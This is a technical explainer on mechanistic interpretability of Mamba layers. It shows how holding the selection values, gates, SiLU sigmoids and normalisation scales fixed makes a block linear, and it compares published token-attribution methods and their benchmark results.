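# Reading Mamba layers as linear maps with their selection values held fixed

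## Mamba layers, and how frozen attention patterns are used to read transformers

Mamba is a neural-network architecture for processing sequences, mainly text but also audio and DNA. Gu and Dao (2023) proposed it in *Mamba* as an alternative to the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer compares each new piece of text with everything before it, so the computation needed for training grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it once per step. Unlike in earlier models of its family, the state space models, the input determines what enters the memory, what comes out and how fast the old content fades. In Gu and Dao's benchmarks, their models generally matched transformers of twice the size. In 2024, AI21 Labs trained Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter model that combines Mamba layers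 with transformer layers.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what it computes. A standard simplification for transformers is to record how strongly each position in a text draws on each earlier one, treat those strengths as constants, and study the linear map that remains. Researchers can try the same with Mamba by holding its input-dependent selection values fixed. How much this explains depends on details of both architectures.

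### Attention heads and the freezing trick

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. An embedding matrix W_E turns each token into a vector, and each layer in turn adds something to that vector. An unembedding matrix W_U then turns the final vector into logits, one score per vocabulary entry, which give the model's prediction of the next token. The vector that the layers add to is called the residual stream. Each token position has its own, and at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.

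Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, wrote a head in a form that pulls apart two jobs: choosing the positions to draw on, and determining what comes over from them. With x(s) for the residual stream at position s, the head's output at position t is

```
out(t)  =  Σ_s A(t,s) · W_OV · x(s)          W_OV = W_O W_V

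A(t,s)  =  exp(score(t,s)) / Σ_r≤t exp(score(t,r))
score(t,s)  =  x(t)ᵀ · W_QK · x(s)           W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K
```

Here W_V extracts a value vector from the source position and W_O writes the weighted sum back into the stream. The rows of the attention pattern A sum to 1, and A(t,s) is zero whenever s comes after t. Elhage and colleagues multiply W_OV by the embedding and unembedding matrices and call the result the OV circuit (for output and value). They call the bilinear form built on W_QK the QK circuit (for query and key). They write the head as A ⊗ W_OV, meaning that A mixes positions while W_OV acts on the vector at each position separately.

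The head is nonlinear only in how it computes A. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagine running the model twice, collecting every head's attention pattern in the first run and using those patterns in place of the computed ones in the second. The logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so they split exactly into one contribution per source token. This holds for attention-only models, which lack the MLP layers of ordinary transformers. MLP layers are nonlinear, act on each position separately and hold about two thirds of the parameters. The analysis also ignores layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by a factor that depends on the vector.

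The frozen map holds for only one text, because a different text produces a different attention pattern A. W_OV and W_QK are learned weight matrices and are the same for every text. The split is useful because one can study each matrix once and expect the result to carry over to other texts.

This approach can work well on a small model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer, one-head transformers to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63, with about 99.9% accuracy. They found that the QK circuit raises the attention score by about 1.24 for each step up in the source integer, almost regardless of the destination token, so an integer gets roughly 3.4 times the weight of the integer just below it. The OV circuit raises the logit of the integer the head attends to, and does so reliably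 for all but the smallest few integers. Together, these circuits make the head put most of its weight on the largest integer and copy it to the output.

Gross and colleagues used the split to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Checking every possible input takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Treating the circuits separately reduced that to about 2²⁵ and still guaranteed 95% accuracy on average. Shorter proofs that relied more on the interpretation guaranteed much less, around 70% for one of them, so the interpretation left out some of what the weights do.

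The separation also limits the model. A single head scores the pair (source, destination) and the pair (source, predicted token), but has no term for all three tokens together. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that has learned to raise the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and they often found errors of this kind.

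### Path expansion with two layers

Because every layer adds to the residual stream, a model with frozen patterns is a product of simple factors, and one can multiply the product out. For two attention layers, with h1 running over the heads of the first and h2 over those of the second:

```
logits = (I ⊗ W_U) · (I + Σ_h2 A^h2 ⊗ W_OV^h2)
                   · (I + Σ_h1 A^h1 ⊗ W_OV^h1) · (I ⊗ W_E) · tokens

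       = (  I ⊗ W_U W_E
          + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E
          + Σ_h2 Σ_h1 (A^h2 A^h1) ⊗ W_U W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E  ) · tokens
```

This is path expansion. The top line is the direct path from embedding to unembedding, which can only reflect which token tends to follow which. The middle line has one term for each head in either layer. The bottom line has one term for each pair of a first-layer head and a second-layer head, through which information passes in turn. Each pair acts like a single head with pattern A^h2 A^h1 and value map W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend one token back make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. With twelve heads per layer, the expansion has 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms, and the count grows quickly with depth.

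Elhage and colleagues tested whether pairs of heads matter by rerunning a two-layer model with its attention patterns fixed at their recorded values. In the first run, they saved each head's output but did not add it to the residual stream. In each later run, they used the outputs saved from the previous run in place of the live ones, which admitted paths through one more head. The drop in prediction error from one run to the next measures what the longer paths contribute. Two-head paths contributed little in this model.

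The two layers do interact, however, because the same model contains induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. After "Harry Potter … Harry", they raise the logit of "Potter". This takes two layers. A first-layer head that looks one token back writes into the stream at "Potter" that the previous token was "Harry". A second-layer head at the later "Harry" then matches the key at "Potter", puts its attention weight there and copies "Potter". Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of the first head feeds the key of the second. In Q-composition it feeds the query, and in V-composition it feeds the value, which produces the virtual heads.

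Only V-composition appears as a path in the expansion above. K- and Q-composition work by changing A^h2, which the frozen expansion takes as given. So the expansion is exact, but it treats the result of the model's most interesting computation as a constant. Elhage and colleagues addressed this by expanding the second layer's QK circuit into paths too, and later transformer research has studied the attention patterns directly.

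### The Mamba-1 block

Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba model on the induction task, using sequences of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 16. The model solved the task perfectly at every length they tested, up to 1,048,576 tokens. It has no attention pattern to record, so anyone interpreting its weights has to start with what the block computes.

A Mamba model is a stack of identical blocks around a residual stream, with no separate MLP layers. The sizes below are for mamba-370m, a released model with 48 blocks and a residual stream 1024 numbers wide. The vector u(t) is the residual stream at position t after a normalisation step, the subscript e indexes the 2048 channels, and n indexes the 16 state modes.

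```


size
z(t)   = W_in u(t)                                             2048
x(t)   = SiLU( conv( z(t−3), z(t−2), z(t−1), z(t) ) )          2048

B(t)   = W_B x(t)                                                16
C(t)   = W_C x(t)                                                16
Δ(t)   = softplus( W_Δ x(t) + b )                              2048

hₑₙ(t) = exp(Δₑ(t) Aₑₙ) · hₑₙ(t−1)  +  Δₑ(t) Bₙ(t) xₑ(t)   2048 × 16
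yₑ(t)  = Σₙ Cₙ(t) hₑₙ(t)  +  Dₑ xₑ(t)                          2048

g(t)   = SiLU( W_gate u(t) )                                   2048
out(t) = W_out ( y(t) ⊙ g(t) )                                 1024
```

The input projection W_in doubles the width to 2048, and each of these 2048 numbers is a channel. The convolution then replaces each channel's value with a weighted sum of that value and the same channel's values at the three previous positions, plus a bias. Each channel has its own four learned weights and bias, and the convolution does not mix channels. SiLU multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, which leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero.

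The block computes its selection values from the resulting vector x(t). These values are the write vector B(t), the read vector C(t), a step size Δ for each channel, and the decays that follow from Δ. The matrix W_Δ has low rank because it maps the 2048 channels to 64 numbers and then back to 2048. The softplus function, log(1 + eᵛ), keeps Δ positive.

Each channel has a memory of 16 numbers, the state modes, and each mode has a learned constant Aₑₙ that is always negative. The factor exp(ΔA) therefore lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the old content that remains after the current token. Gu and Dao initialize A from −1 to −16 across the modes. At a step size Δ of 0.01, the slowest mode keeps 99% of its content per token and the fastest about 85%. At a step size of 3, even the slowest keeps only 5%. Since Δ also multiplies the write term, a large step replaces the old content with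 the current token, while a step near zero keeps the old content and skips the token.

In one special case this reduces to a familiar gate. Gu and Dao take a single mode with A = −1 and B = 1, and with their full formula for the write term the update becomes

```
h(t) = (1 − g(t)) · h(t−1) + g(t) · x(t)
```

where g(t) is a sigmoid of a linear function of the input, as in older gated recurrent networks. The full formula has an extra factor (exp(ΔA) − 1)/(ΔA) in front of ΔB. The block as implemented drops that factor, which is close to 1 when ΔA is small.

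The read-out yₑ is the sum of a channel's 16 modes, weighted by C(t), plus a direct term Dₑxₑ(t) that bypasses the memory. A second branch of the block computes the output gate g(t) without using the recurrence, and the block multiplies y by g(t) channel by channel. W_out then maps the 2048 channels back to 1024 numbers, which the block adds to the residual stream.

Gu and Dao argue that the output gate and the selection values have different functions, because the gate acts within one position and does not control what passes between positions. They tested this with a task in which the model must reproduce a few marked tokens scattered at random among filler. A Mamba block with the gate but with input-independent Δ, B and C got 56.4% right. A block with selection but no gate got 97.0%, and the full block got 99.8%.

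Each channel has its own recurrence, but the selection values depend on all the channels. The update of hₑₙ doesn't use the stored content of any other channel. But Δₑ(t), B(t) and C(t) are functions of the whole vector x(t), and all 2048 channels share the same B and C. So if another channel's value changes at an earlier token, the change can reach yₑ(t) only through the selection values. The block computes 2080 selection numbers per token (2048 step sizes, 16 entries of B and 16 of C), and from the step sizes and the constants A it gets 32,768 separate decays.

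The other is that the selection values depend on the layer's input and never on its stored state. Gu and Dao's description of a selective C as letting the model adjust its dynamics according to "context (hidden states)" can mislead, because in their algorithm C is a linear projection of x(t), and the hidden state is only what C multiplies. One could therefore compute a layer's Δ, B and C for a whole text before running its recurrence. The gates of an LSTM, an older recurrent design, do depend on the previous hidden state. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II*, a post on the theory behind Mamba's successor, explains that unrolling Mamba's recurrence therefore gives a single matrix acting across positions, with a definite weight for each earlier input, while general nonlinear recurrent networks such as LSTMs have no such form. The independence holds only within a layer, because the input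 to the thirtieth block already contains whatever the first twenty-nine computed from their hidden states.

### What Mamba-2 changes

Dao and Gu introduced Mamba-2 in *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), mainly to make training faster. (SSM stands for state space model, the family of recurrences to which Mamba belongs.) They group the channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128, and all channels and state modes within a head share a single decay at each token. The code in *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part III* stores the decay with one entry per token and head. A layer with 2048 channels in heads of 64 would have 32 decays per token, compared with 32,768 in the Mamba-1 block above. Dao and Gu regard this sharing as a slight loss of expressive power, but it lets the layer run as ordinary matrix multiplication, which modern chips do fastest, and makes it practical to use more state modes.

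*Transformers to SSMs* (2024), a paper on distilling transformers into recurrent models, describes two further changes, both to the rest of the block. Mamba-2 computes the selection values in parallel with the channel inputs, whereas Mamba-1 computes them afterwards from x(t). Mamba-2 also adds a normalisation layer just before the output projection to keep larger models stable in training. This layer is one more operation that depends on the data. The shared decay, however, makes the recurrence easier to read, because it is a single number per head and token that factors out of the sum over modes, leaving a plain dot product of C and B.

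## What must be held fixed before a Mamba layer is linear

The recurrence inside a Mamba block is not linear because its coefficients Δ, B and C change with the text. Recording and reusing these selection values, as Elhage and colleagues did with attention patterns, makes the recurrence exactly linear in its own input x(t). Extending this linearity to the residual stream requires recording more values, because the block also multiplies by text-dependent values in three other places.

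### Unrolling the recurrence

Take one channel with one state mode, start from an empty memory, and drop the subscripts. The first three updates are

```
h(1) = Δ(1)B(1)x(1)

h(2) = exp(Δ(2)A) · Δ(1)B(1)x(1)  +  Δ(2)B(2)x(2)

h(3) = exp((Δ(2)+Δ(3))A) · Δ(1)B(1)x(1)
       + exp(Δ(3)A) · Δ(2)B(2)x(2)  +  Δ(3)B(3)x(3)
```

Each update multiplies everything already in memory by one more decay factor. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so what token 1 wrote reaches token 3 with a decay that depends only on the sum Δ(2) + Δ(3). This sum of the step sizes over the tokens after s up to t is the accumulated step. Reading the memory out with C(t) and adding up the modes gives, for channel e,

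```
yₑ(t)    =  Σ_s≤t αₑ(t,s) · xₑ(s)  +  Dₑ xₑ(t)

αₑ(t,s)  =  Σₙ Cₙ(t) · exp( Aₑₙ · [Δₑ(s+1) + … + Δₑ(t)] ) · Δₑ(s) Bₙ(s)
```

When s = t, the bracket is empty and the exponential equals 1. The token weight αₑ(t,s) is the factor by which the channel's input at position s enters its output at position t. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) derived this form in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* and called the matrix of weights for one channel a hidden attention matrix. In the older state space models, Δ, B and C are the same for every text, so the matrix is constant and nothing needs to be held fixed.

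Mamba's matrix partly resembles an attention pattern. Both are zero wherever s comes after t, and both weight earlier positions by amounts that depend on the text. But Mamba applies no softmax, so the rows of its matrix need not sum to 1. Its weights can also be negative, because B and C are linear projections that can take either sign. Mamba also has far more matrices. A transformer layer has one per head, while the mamba-370m block described earlier has 2048, one per channel, and each is a sum over 16 modes. Building one takes memory that grows with the square of the text's length. Ali and colleagues avoid this in the model itself but not in the analysis.

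To illustrate the formula, take one channel with one mode, A = −1, B = 1 at every token, C = 1 at token 3, and D = 0. The step sizes at tokens 1 to 3 are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the inputs are 2, 0 and 1.

| Token s | Input x(s) | Written, Δ·B·x | Accumulated step to token 3 | Decay | Contribution to y(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.819 | 1.637 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.905 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
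| Total | | | | | 1.737 |

Running the recurrence forwards gives the same answer. The memory holds 2 after the first token and 1.810 after the second. At the third it decays to 1.637 and gains 0.1.

These numbers use the simplified write rule ΔB. *Sequential Token Merging* (2025), a paper on vision models built from Mamba layers, gives the full rule, which has an extra factor. With the full rule, token 1 would write 1.264 instead of 2, and the total would be 1.130. The recurrence is linear under either rule, but rebuilding a layer's token weights with the wrong one gives wrong numbers, and the error is largest where Δ is large.

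The direct term Dₑxₑ(t) is linear and belongs on the diagonal of the map, but it can be much larger than the memory's contribution there. *SSM-CGM* (2025), which presents a model for forecasting blood glucose, therefore leaves D out when it computes how much each past reading counts. It then rescales the weights into positive shares that sum to 1. Such shares rank the past readings, but they no longer add up to the layer's output.

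The layer is linear only in x, the input to the recurrence, and only while Δ, B and C are held at their recorded values. If the first input in the example doubles from 2 to 4, the fixed-gate map gives token 1 a contribution of 3.275. The real layer would compute a new Δ from the new input. If that raised Δ(1) from 1 to 2, token 1 would contribute 6.550.

### From the recurrence back to the residual stream

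Interpreters want to know what the block does to the residual stream, since that is what other layers write to and read from. Normalisation, W_in, the convolution and the SiLU come between the residual stream and the recurrence's input x(t), and the output gate and W_out come after the recurrence. As the linear map is extended to include each operation, one can ask what to hold fixed and whether anything is left over that can't be attributed to any token.

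| Rung | Quantity to hold fixed | Output is then linear in | Constant left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Δ, B and C | x, the recurrence's input | none, if the memory starts empty |
| Output gate and W_out | the gate g(t) | x | none |
| SiLU | the sigmoid of v(t) | v, the convolution's output | none |
| Convolution and W_in | nothing | u, the normalised stream | the convolution's bias |
| Normalisation before the block | its scale | the residual stream | none for RMSNorm, a shift for LayerNorm |
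| Mamba-2 only: normalisation before W_out | its scale | the same | the offset, if there is one |

The output gate is easy to handle because multiplying by g(t) is linear once g(t) is fixed. The result is exact, and W_out is also linear because it has no bias in the block as given earlier.

SiLU(v) is v times the sigmoid of v, so holding the sigmoid fixed makes the SiLU linear. Suppose the first input in the example, x(1) = 2, came from v(1) = 2.218. The sigmoid of 2.218 is 0.902, and 0.902 × 2.218 is 2. With 0.902 as a fixed multiplier, the weight of v(1) in y(3) is 0.819 × 0.902, or about 0.738, and its contribution is again 1.64. This is exact for the given text, but it does not give the effect of a small change in v. At v = −2, for example, the sigmoid is 0.12 while the slope of the SiLU is −0.09, so the fixed multiplier has the wrong sign. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026),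 which compares explanations of image models, describes earlier work that found theoretical limitations at the same parts of the block: the SiLU, the selective recurrence and the output gate.

The convolution needs no recorded values, since its weights are the same for every text. Its bias, though, adds a number to v(t) that came from no token. The fixed-gate map multiplies this number by the sigmoid, the token weights and the gate, which leaves a constant term in the output. The term is constant in that it does not multiply any token's vector, but its size changes from one text to the next because all of those multipliers do.

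Normalisation is the last step that has to be made linear. According to *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026), Mamba models most commonly use RMSNorm, which divides each token's vector by a measure of its length. With that divisor held fixed, the step is exactly linear. Some vision versions use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the vector's mean and adds a learned shift. Subtracting the mean is already linear, and the shift becomes another constant.

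With every rung in place, the block's output is

```
out(t)  =  Σ_s M(t,s) r(s)  +  c(t)

M(t,s)  =  W_out · diag( g(t) ⊙ Σ_k α(t,s+k) ⊙ σ(s+k) ⊙ w_k ) · W_in · diag(ω) / ρ(s)

c(t)    =  W_out · ( g(t) ⊙ Σ_s α(t,s) ⊙ σ(s) ⊙ b )
```

Here r(s) is the residual stream, ρ(s) its normalisation scale, and ω the learned factors of RMSNorm. σ(s) is the recorded sigmoid. The vector w_k holds the convolution weights for a token k places back, with k from 0 to 3, and b is the convolution's bias. The vector α(t,s) holds the token weights of all 2048 channels, with D added when t = s, and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. The formula sums over k because a token enters the recurrence up to four times, once at its own position and once at each of the next three.

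Each block of mamba-370m has 6177 recorded numbers per token: 2080 selection values, 2048 gate values, 2048 sigmoid values and one scale. The residual stream has 1024 numbers per token.

How much the constants matter depends on the architecture. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, a preprint, measured this on VMamba, an image classifier with LayerNorm shifts, MLP layers and no output gate. They ran an adapted version of MambaLRP, an attribution method that treats the selection values and normalisation denominators as constants and passes the model's score for a class back to the input pixels. If nothing were lost, the pixels' shares would sum to the score, but they missed it by a median of 31% in the smaller model and 19% in the larger one. Kakati and Puhan trace the loss to additive constants in the normalisation, convolution, MLP and classifier layers, though they caution that the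 method's rules for passing scores back also contribute. The original MambaLRP study used a vision model with no MLP layers and no shift in its RMSNorm, so fewer constants could absorb part of the score.

Kakati and Puhan remove the constants by explaining the difference between the class score for an image and the score for a reference image, such as random noise. A bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels. The shares they compute sum to the difference with an error of around one part in ten million. They also planted four faults in their own code to see whether checking the sum would catch them. An incorrect SiLU derivative left the sums intact, and only a separate comparison with the model's gradients exposed it, so a correct sum does not show that the decomposition is correct.

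### Which rungs the published methods include

Ali and colleagues fix only the selection values and look at α alone, so their maps run from the recurrence's input, after the convolution has mixed neighbouring tokens, to its output before the gate. They average α over hundreds of channels to get one picture per layer. Positive and negative weights can cancel in that average, so a good or bad score for the picture is only indirect evidence about the linear map. For the plots that compare Mamba with transformers, they also take absolute values and rescale them, which removes the signs.

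In the follow-up, *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024) include most of the remaining steps. They write a channel's whole path as a product of four matrices: the gate, α, the recorded sigmoids and the convolution. They leave out W_in and W_out because these do not move information between tokens, and they ignore biases. For Mamba-2 they add a diagonal matrix with one recorded normalisation scale per head. Their formula does not include the normalisation in front of the block.

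Both papers tested their maps on ViM, an image classifier that runs Mamba layers over the patches of an image in both directions. The test blacks out from 10% to 90% of the pixels, in the order of relevance that a heatmap assigns, and measures the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The score is the area under the accuracy curve. If the heatmap is good, removing the most relevant pixels first should make accuracy fall quickly, giving a low score, and removing the least relevant first should leave accuracy mostly intact, giving a high score. Each paper built heatmaps in three ways. Raw attention averages the maps across layers, rollout multiplies the layers' maps together, and attribution weights each map by the gradient of the predicted class.

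| Heatmap | Selection values only | With gate, SiLU and convolution | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first (lower is better) | | | |
| Raw attention | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| Attribution | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Least relevant first (higher is better) | | | |
| Raw attention | 34.0 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| Rollout | 41.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| Attribution | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |

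Holding more of the layer's values fixed improves every score. The comparison with the transformer is weaker evidence because it involves a different model, and Ali and colleagues warn against concluding from it that one architecture is easier to explain. Their method scored low both when the most relevant patches were blacked out first, where a low score is good, and when the least relevant were blacked out first, where a low score is bad. They suggest that ViM may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches and that blurring the patches would be a useful second test.

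Zimerman and colleagues also tested which rungs account for the improvement. They compared attribution heatmaps with outlines of the object in each picture and counted the pixels that each heatmap correctly marked as inside or outside the outline.

| Parts included in the map | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|
| All parts | 79.6% |
| All but the SiLU | 79.3% |
| All but the output gate | 75.1% |
| Recurrence alone | 72.4% |
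| All but the convolution | 70.0% |

The convolution matters a great deal here, and the SiLU hardly at all. Surprisingly, a map with the gate and the SiLU but no convolution (last row) does worse than the recurrence alone, which lacks all three. So adding parts does not steadily improve the map. The gains also depend on how one builds the heatmap. With raw attention, the full map reaches 67.66% and the selection-only version 67.64%, although the full map has higher average precision (80.0 against 74.9). Overlap with the object is also an imperfect target, since a classifier may use the background.

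There are fewer results for text. The conference version of the hidden-attention paper (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025) reports two tests on language models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters, using ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. One adds words to an empty input in order of relevance and tracks how fast the model's answer recovers. The other removes the least relevant words first and measures how far the output drifts. Zimerman and colleagues repeated both tests with the fuller map. The recovery score rose from 0.915 to 0.934 in the smaller model and from 0.918 to 0.939 in the larger one. The drift fell from 1.765 to 1.588 in the smaller model and from 1.239 to 1.082 in the larger one. All four results improved, but by much less than on images.

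Zimerman and colleagues also used their maps in AMPLIFY, an existing prompting technique that runs an attribution method on a small model and inserts what it finds into a larger model's prompt. The larger models answered more questions correctly with the fuller map than with the selection-only map in five of six comparisons. On Snarks, a test of spotting sarcasm, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 56.2% with the fuller map and 53.1% with the selection-only map. This is weak evidence that the fuller map is faithful, because a prompt can help for many reasons.

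### Splitting the SiLU instead of fixing it

With the recorded sigmoid, the credit one token gets depends on its neighbours, because the sigmoid is computed from v(t), which sums contributions from four neighbouring tokens. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, avoid this problem by applying the SiLU separately to each of the four contributions before adding them. They also hold the selection values and the output gate fixed, and include the D term and the convolution. Each contribution then depends on only one token, apart from the fixed values.

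The SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. Suppose two neighbouring tokens contribute 2 and −1 to the SiLU's input. The input is then 1, and SiLU(1) is 0.731. Applying the SiLU to each contribution separately gives 1.762 and −0.269, which add up to 1.493, about twice the true value. Holding the sigmoid fixed at 0.731, its value at the summed input, splits the output into 1.462 and −0.731, which add up to the correct 0.731.

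Pitorro and Treviso measured the resulting error as the average difference between a layer's true output and their reconstruction. In a 48-layer Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, it was 0.21 over the first third of the layers, 0.45 over the middle third and 0.57 over the last. The error grows with depth, but these averages are not scaled by the size of the output, so they don't show how large the error is relative to it. The other SiLU approximations they tried, including Taylor expansions, did worse.

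They then removed the cause of the error by training the model further on about a billion tokens of web text while gradually replacing the SiLU with the identity function, which leaves the convolution's output unchanged. The decomposition error dropped to zero. On German-to-English translation, the retrained model scored 83.3 on COMET, an automatic measure of quality, against 83.4 for the original. A third model, which kept its SiLU but got the same extra training, reached 83.6, so 0.3 points is a fairer estimate of the quality lost by removing the SiLU. *Transformers to SSMs* also switched this activation off before distilling transformers into Mamba models. Fixing the sigmoid gives an exact split in the original model without retraining, by moving the interaction between neighbouring tokens into the fixed multiplier.

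In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso treat Mamba-2's extra normalisation layer in the usual way, holding its scale at the recorded value and dropping its offset because the offset belongs to no token. They add the convolution's bias to one of the four contributions, which keeps it in the sum but credits it to a token that did not produce it.

### Tests where the right answer is known

A copying task gives a rough idea of what a correct map should look like. Pitorro and Treviso trained models with eight layers and 13 million parameters to repeat a string of 50 tokens after a separator. To copy a token, the model must draw on its earlier occurrence or a nearby position, so a correct map should have a bright diagonal. They took the diagonal and its two neighbours as the target and scored each map by its AUC for separating target positions from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

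For Mamba-2, the version of *LATIM* that scores a token by the length of its contribution vector reached an AUC of 0.98, while the selection-only map of Ali and colleagues reached 0.79. The share of target positions among the top-ranked ones was 0.74 against 0.39. For Mamba-1 the gap was small, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.84. The two methods differ in more than the components they include. *LATIM* measures the length of a vector after W_out, while the selection-only map averages signed weights over channels, so the test does not show which difference produced the gain. The target is also partly a guess. Pitorro and Treviso widened it because both models learned to draw on positions slightly off the diagonal.

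Word alignment in translation is a more natural test. When a model writes an English word, a good map should point to the German word it translates. Pitorro and Treviso fine-tuned models with 130 million and 370 million parameters to translate from German and French, then compared the maps with reference alignments using alignment error rate, where 0 means perfect agreement.

| Method | Layers used | Mamba-1 130M | Mamba-1 370M | Mamba-2 130M | Mamba-2 370M |
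|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection values only | best single layer | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| *LATIM*, vector length | best single layer | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| MambaLRP | all | 0.50 | 0.47 | not defined | not defined |
| *LATIM*, traced to the logits | all | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The table shows only the German test set, which has standard reference alignments. On the other two test sets, whose references came from an automatic aligner, the selection-only maps had error rates of 0.69 to 0.80 and *LATIM*'s vector-length version 0.35 to 0.49. The improvement over the selection-only map is large and holds in every model. However, the best-layer scores overstate both methods' accuracy, because choosing the best layer requires the reference alignments. MambaLRP avoids this choice by using all layers at once. On the test set in the table, it comes within 0.04 of the best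 *LATIM* result on Mamba-1, but on the other two sets its error rates are 0.65 to 0.68, against 0.46 to 0.49 for *LATIM*'s vector-length version. Even an error rate near 0.45 means substantial disagreement with the reference.

Pitorro and Treviso also used their maps to examine a failure. They hid numbers in a long text, each labelled with a made-up key, and asked pretrained Mamba-2 models for the number belonging to one key. With a single key in 1024 tokens, the 370-million-parameter model answered correctly every time. Its accuracy fell to 57.6% with two keys and 33.1% with four. In one failed case with two keys, the *LATIM* map highlighted both the correct number and the wrong one that the model produced, while the selection-only map spread its weight over words such as "determined" and "mentioned". The *LATIM* map is easier to interpret, but nobody knows which tokens the model actually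 used.

### Larger models and newer methods

All the comparisons above date from 2024 and 2025, and the largest model in them has 2.8 billion parameters. Ali and colleagues name model size as a limitation of their study, because much larger Mamba models did not yet exist. More recent papers use the token weights as a tool on bigger models but do not repeat the comparison between rungs.

Nguyen and colleagues read token weights from Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model more than twice the size of the largest one above, to explain why deep sequence models tend to concentrate weight on the first token of a text. Their mathematical model treats depth as continuous time and tracks each token's vector from layer to layer under the selection-only map and normalisation, without the convolution, SiLU or output gate. In the simplest version, where all channels share one step size and one decay constant,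 they prove that from nearly all starting points, every token's vector ends up pointing in the same direction as the first token's or in exactly the opposite direction. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, they found that the weight on the first token grows with depth and dominates in the later layers. The token weights seem to capture something at this scale, but this observation does not show whether including the omitted parts of the block would change the result.

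*Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) unrolls the Mamba-2 recurrence in the same way, but uses the resulting B and C vectors to choose which video tokens to keep. The models it studies process video and text with a mixture of Mamba-2 and attention layers. The next section covers how α splits into B, C and the decay.

Kakati and Puhan question whether the selection values should be fixed at all. The recurrence writes Δ·B·x into memory, and the fixed-gate map credits all of this product to x, although all three factors depend on the input. *MambaLIFT* divides the change from the reference image among the three factors. When several factors change together, it splits their joint effect equally among them. In the example above, token 1 writes 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. If the reference had an input of 0, a step size of 0.5 and the same B, the fixed-gate map would still credit x with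 the full 2, while *MambaLIFT* would credit x with 1.5 and Δ with 0.5. Both answers add up to 2, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

Kakati and Puhan tested whether their division gives better heatmaps, using the pixel-removal test on 1000 held-out ImageNet images and two sizes of VMamba. When they replaced removed pixels with the average colour, *MambaLIFT* beat MambaLRP on both models. When they blurred the pixels instead, as Ali and colleagues had suggested, the two methods were equivalent on the larger model, and on the smaller one they could show only that *MambaLIFT* was not meaningfully worse. The ranking of the methods in this test therefore depends partly on how pixels are removed. Zimerman and colleagues blacked pixels out to measure the gains they reported for the extra rungs, and repeating their comparison with blurred pixels would show how much of those gains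 remains.

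## How much one token counts for another: B, C and the decay between them

Holding a layer's gates fixed turns the token weights α(t,s) into recorded numbers, just as freezing the attention pattern does in a transformer. A transformer's QK circuit also explains those numbers, because one learned matrix scores every pair of tokens in every text. The obvious counterpart in Mamba is the product of the matrices behind C and B, since C(t) is computed from the token that reads the memory and B(s) from the token that wrote to it. This product describes Mamba-2 fairly well, but Mamba-1 and Mamba-3 (published in 2026) less well, because of how the memory changes between the two tokens.

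### Matching a reader with a writer

Suppose that nothing fades, so every decay factor equals 1, and leave the write factor Δ(s) aside for now. The formula for α from the previous section then shrinks to a dot product over the 16 state modes:

```
Σₙ Cₙ(t) Bₙ(s)  =  x(t)ᵀ · W_Cᵀ W_B · x(s)
```

Here x(t) is the vector of all 2048 channel inputs at position t. The expression has the form of a transformer's attention score, with C(t) as the query and B(s) as the key. We call its value the match between the two tokens. The matrix W_CᵀW_B is the same for every text, so one could study it once and reuse the result.

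Linear attention, which is older than Mamba, uses such dot products directly, without a softmax. It can run as a recurrence: each token adds the product of its key and its value to a running sum, and a later token multiplies that sum by its query. *Demystify Mamba in Vision* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares this recurrence with Mamba's. Mamba's memory h takes the place of the running sum, and the channel input x takes the place of the value. Mamba adds a decay, a write factor and the direct term D, and it drops the division that makes the weights in linear attention sum to 1. In the paper's tests on image models, most of Mamba's advantage over linear attention came from the layout of the block around the recurrence and from the decay, which W_CᵀW_B leaves out.

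Trained models do use the key–query form. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) recovers it from the weights of models trained to recall stored pairs. A later section works through this case.

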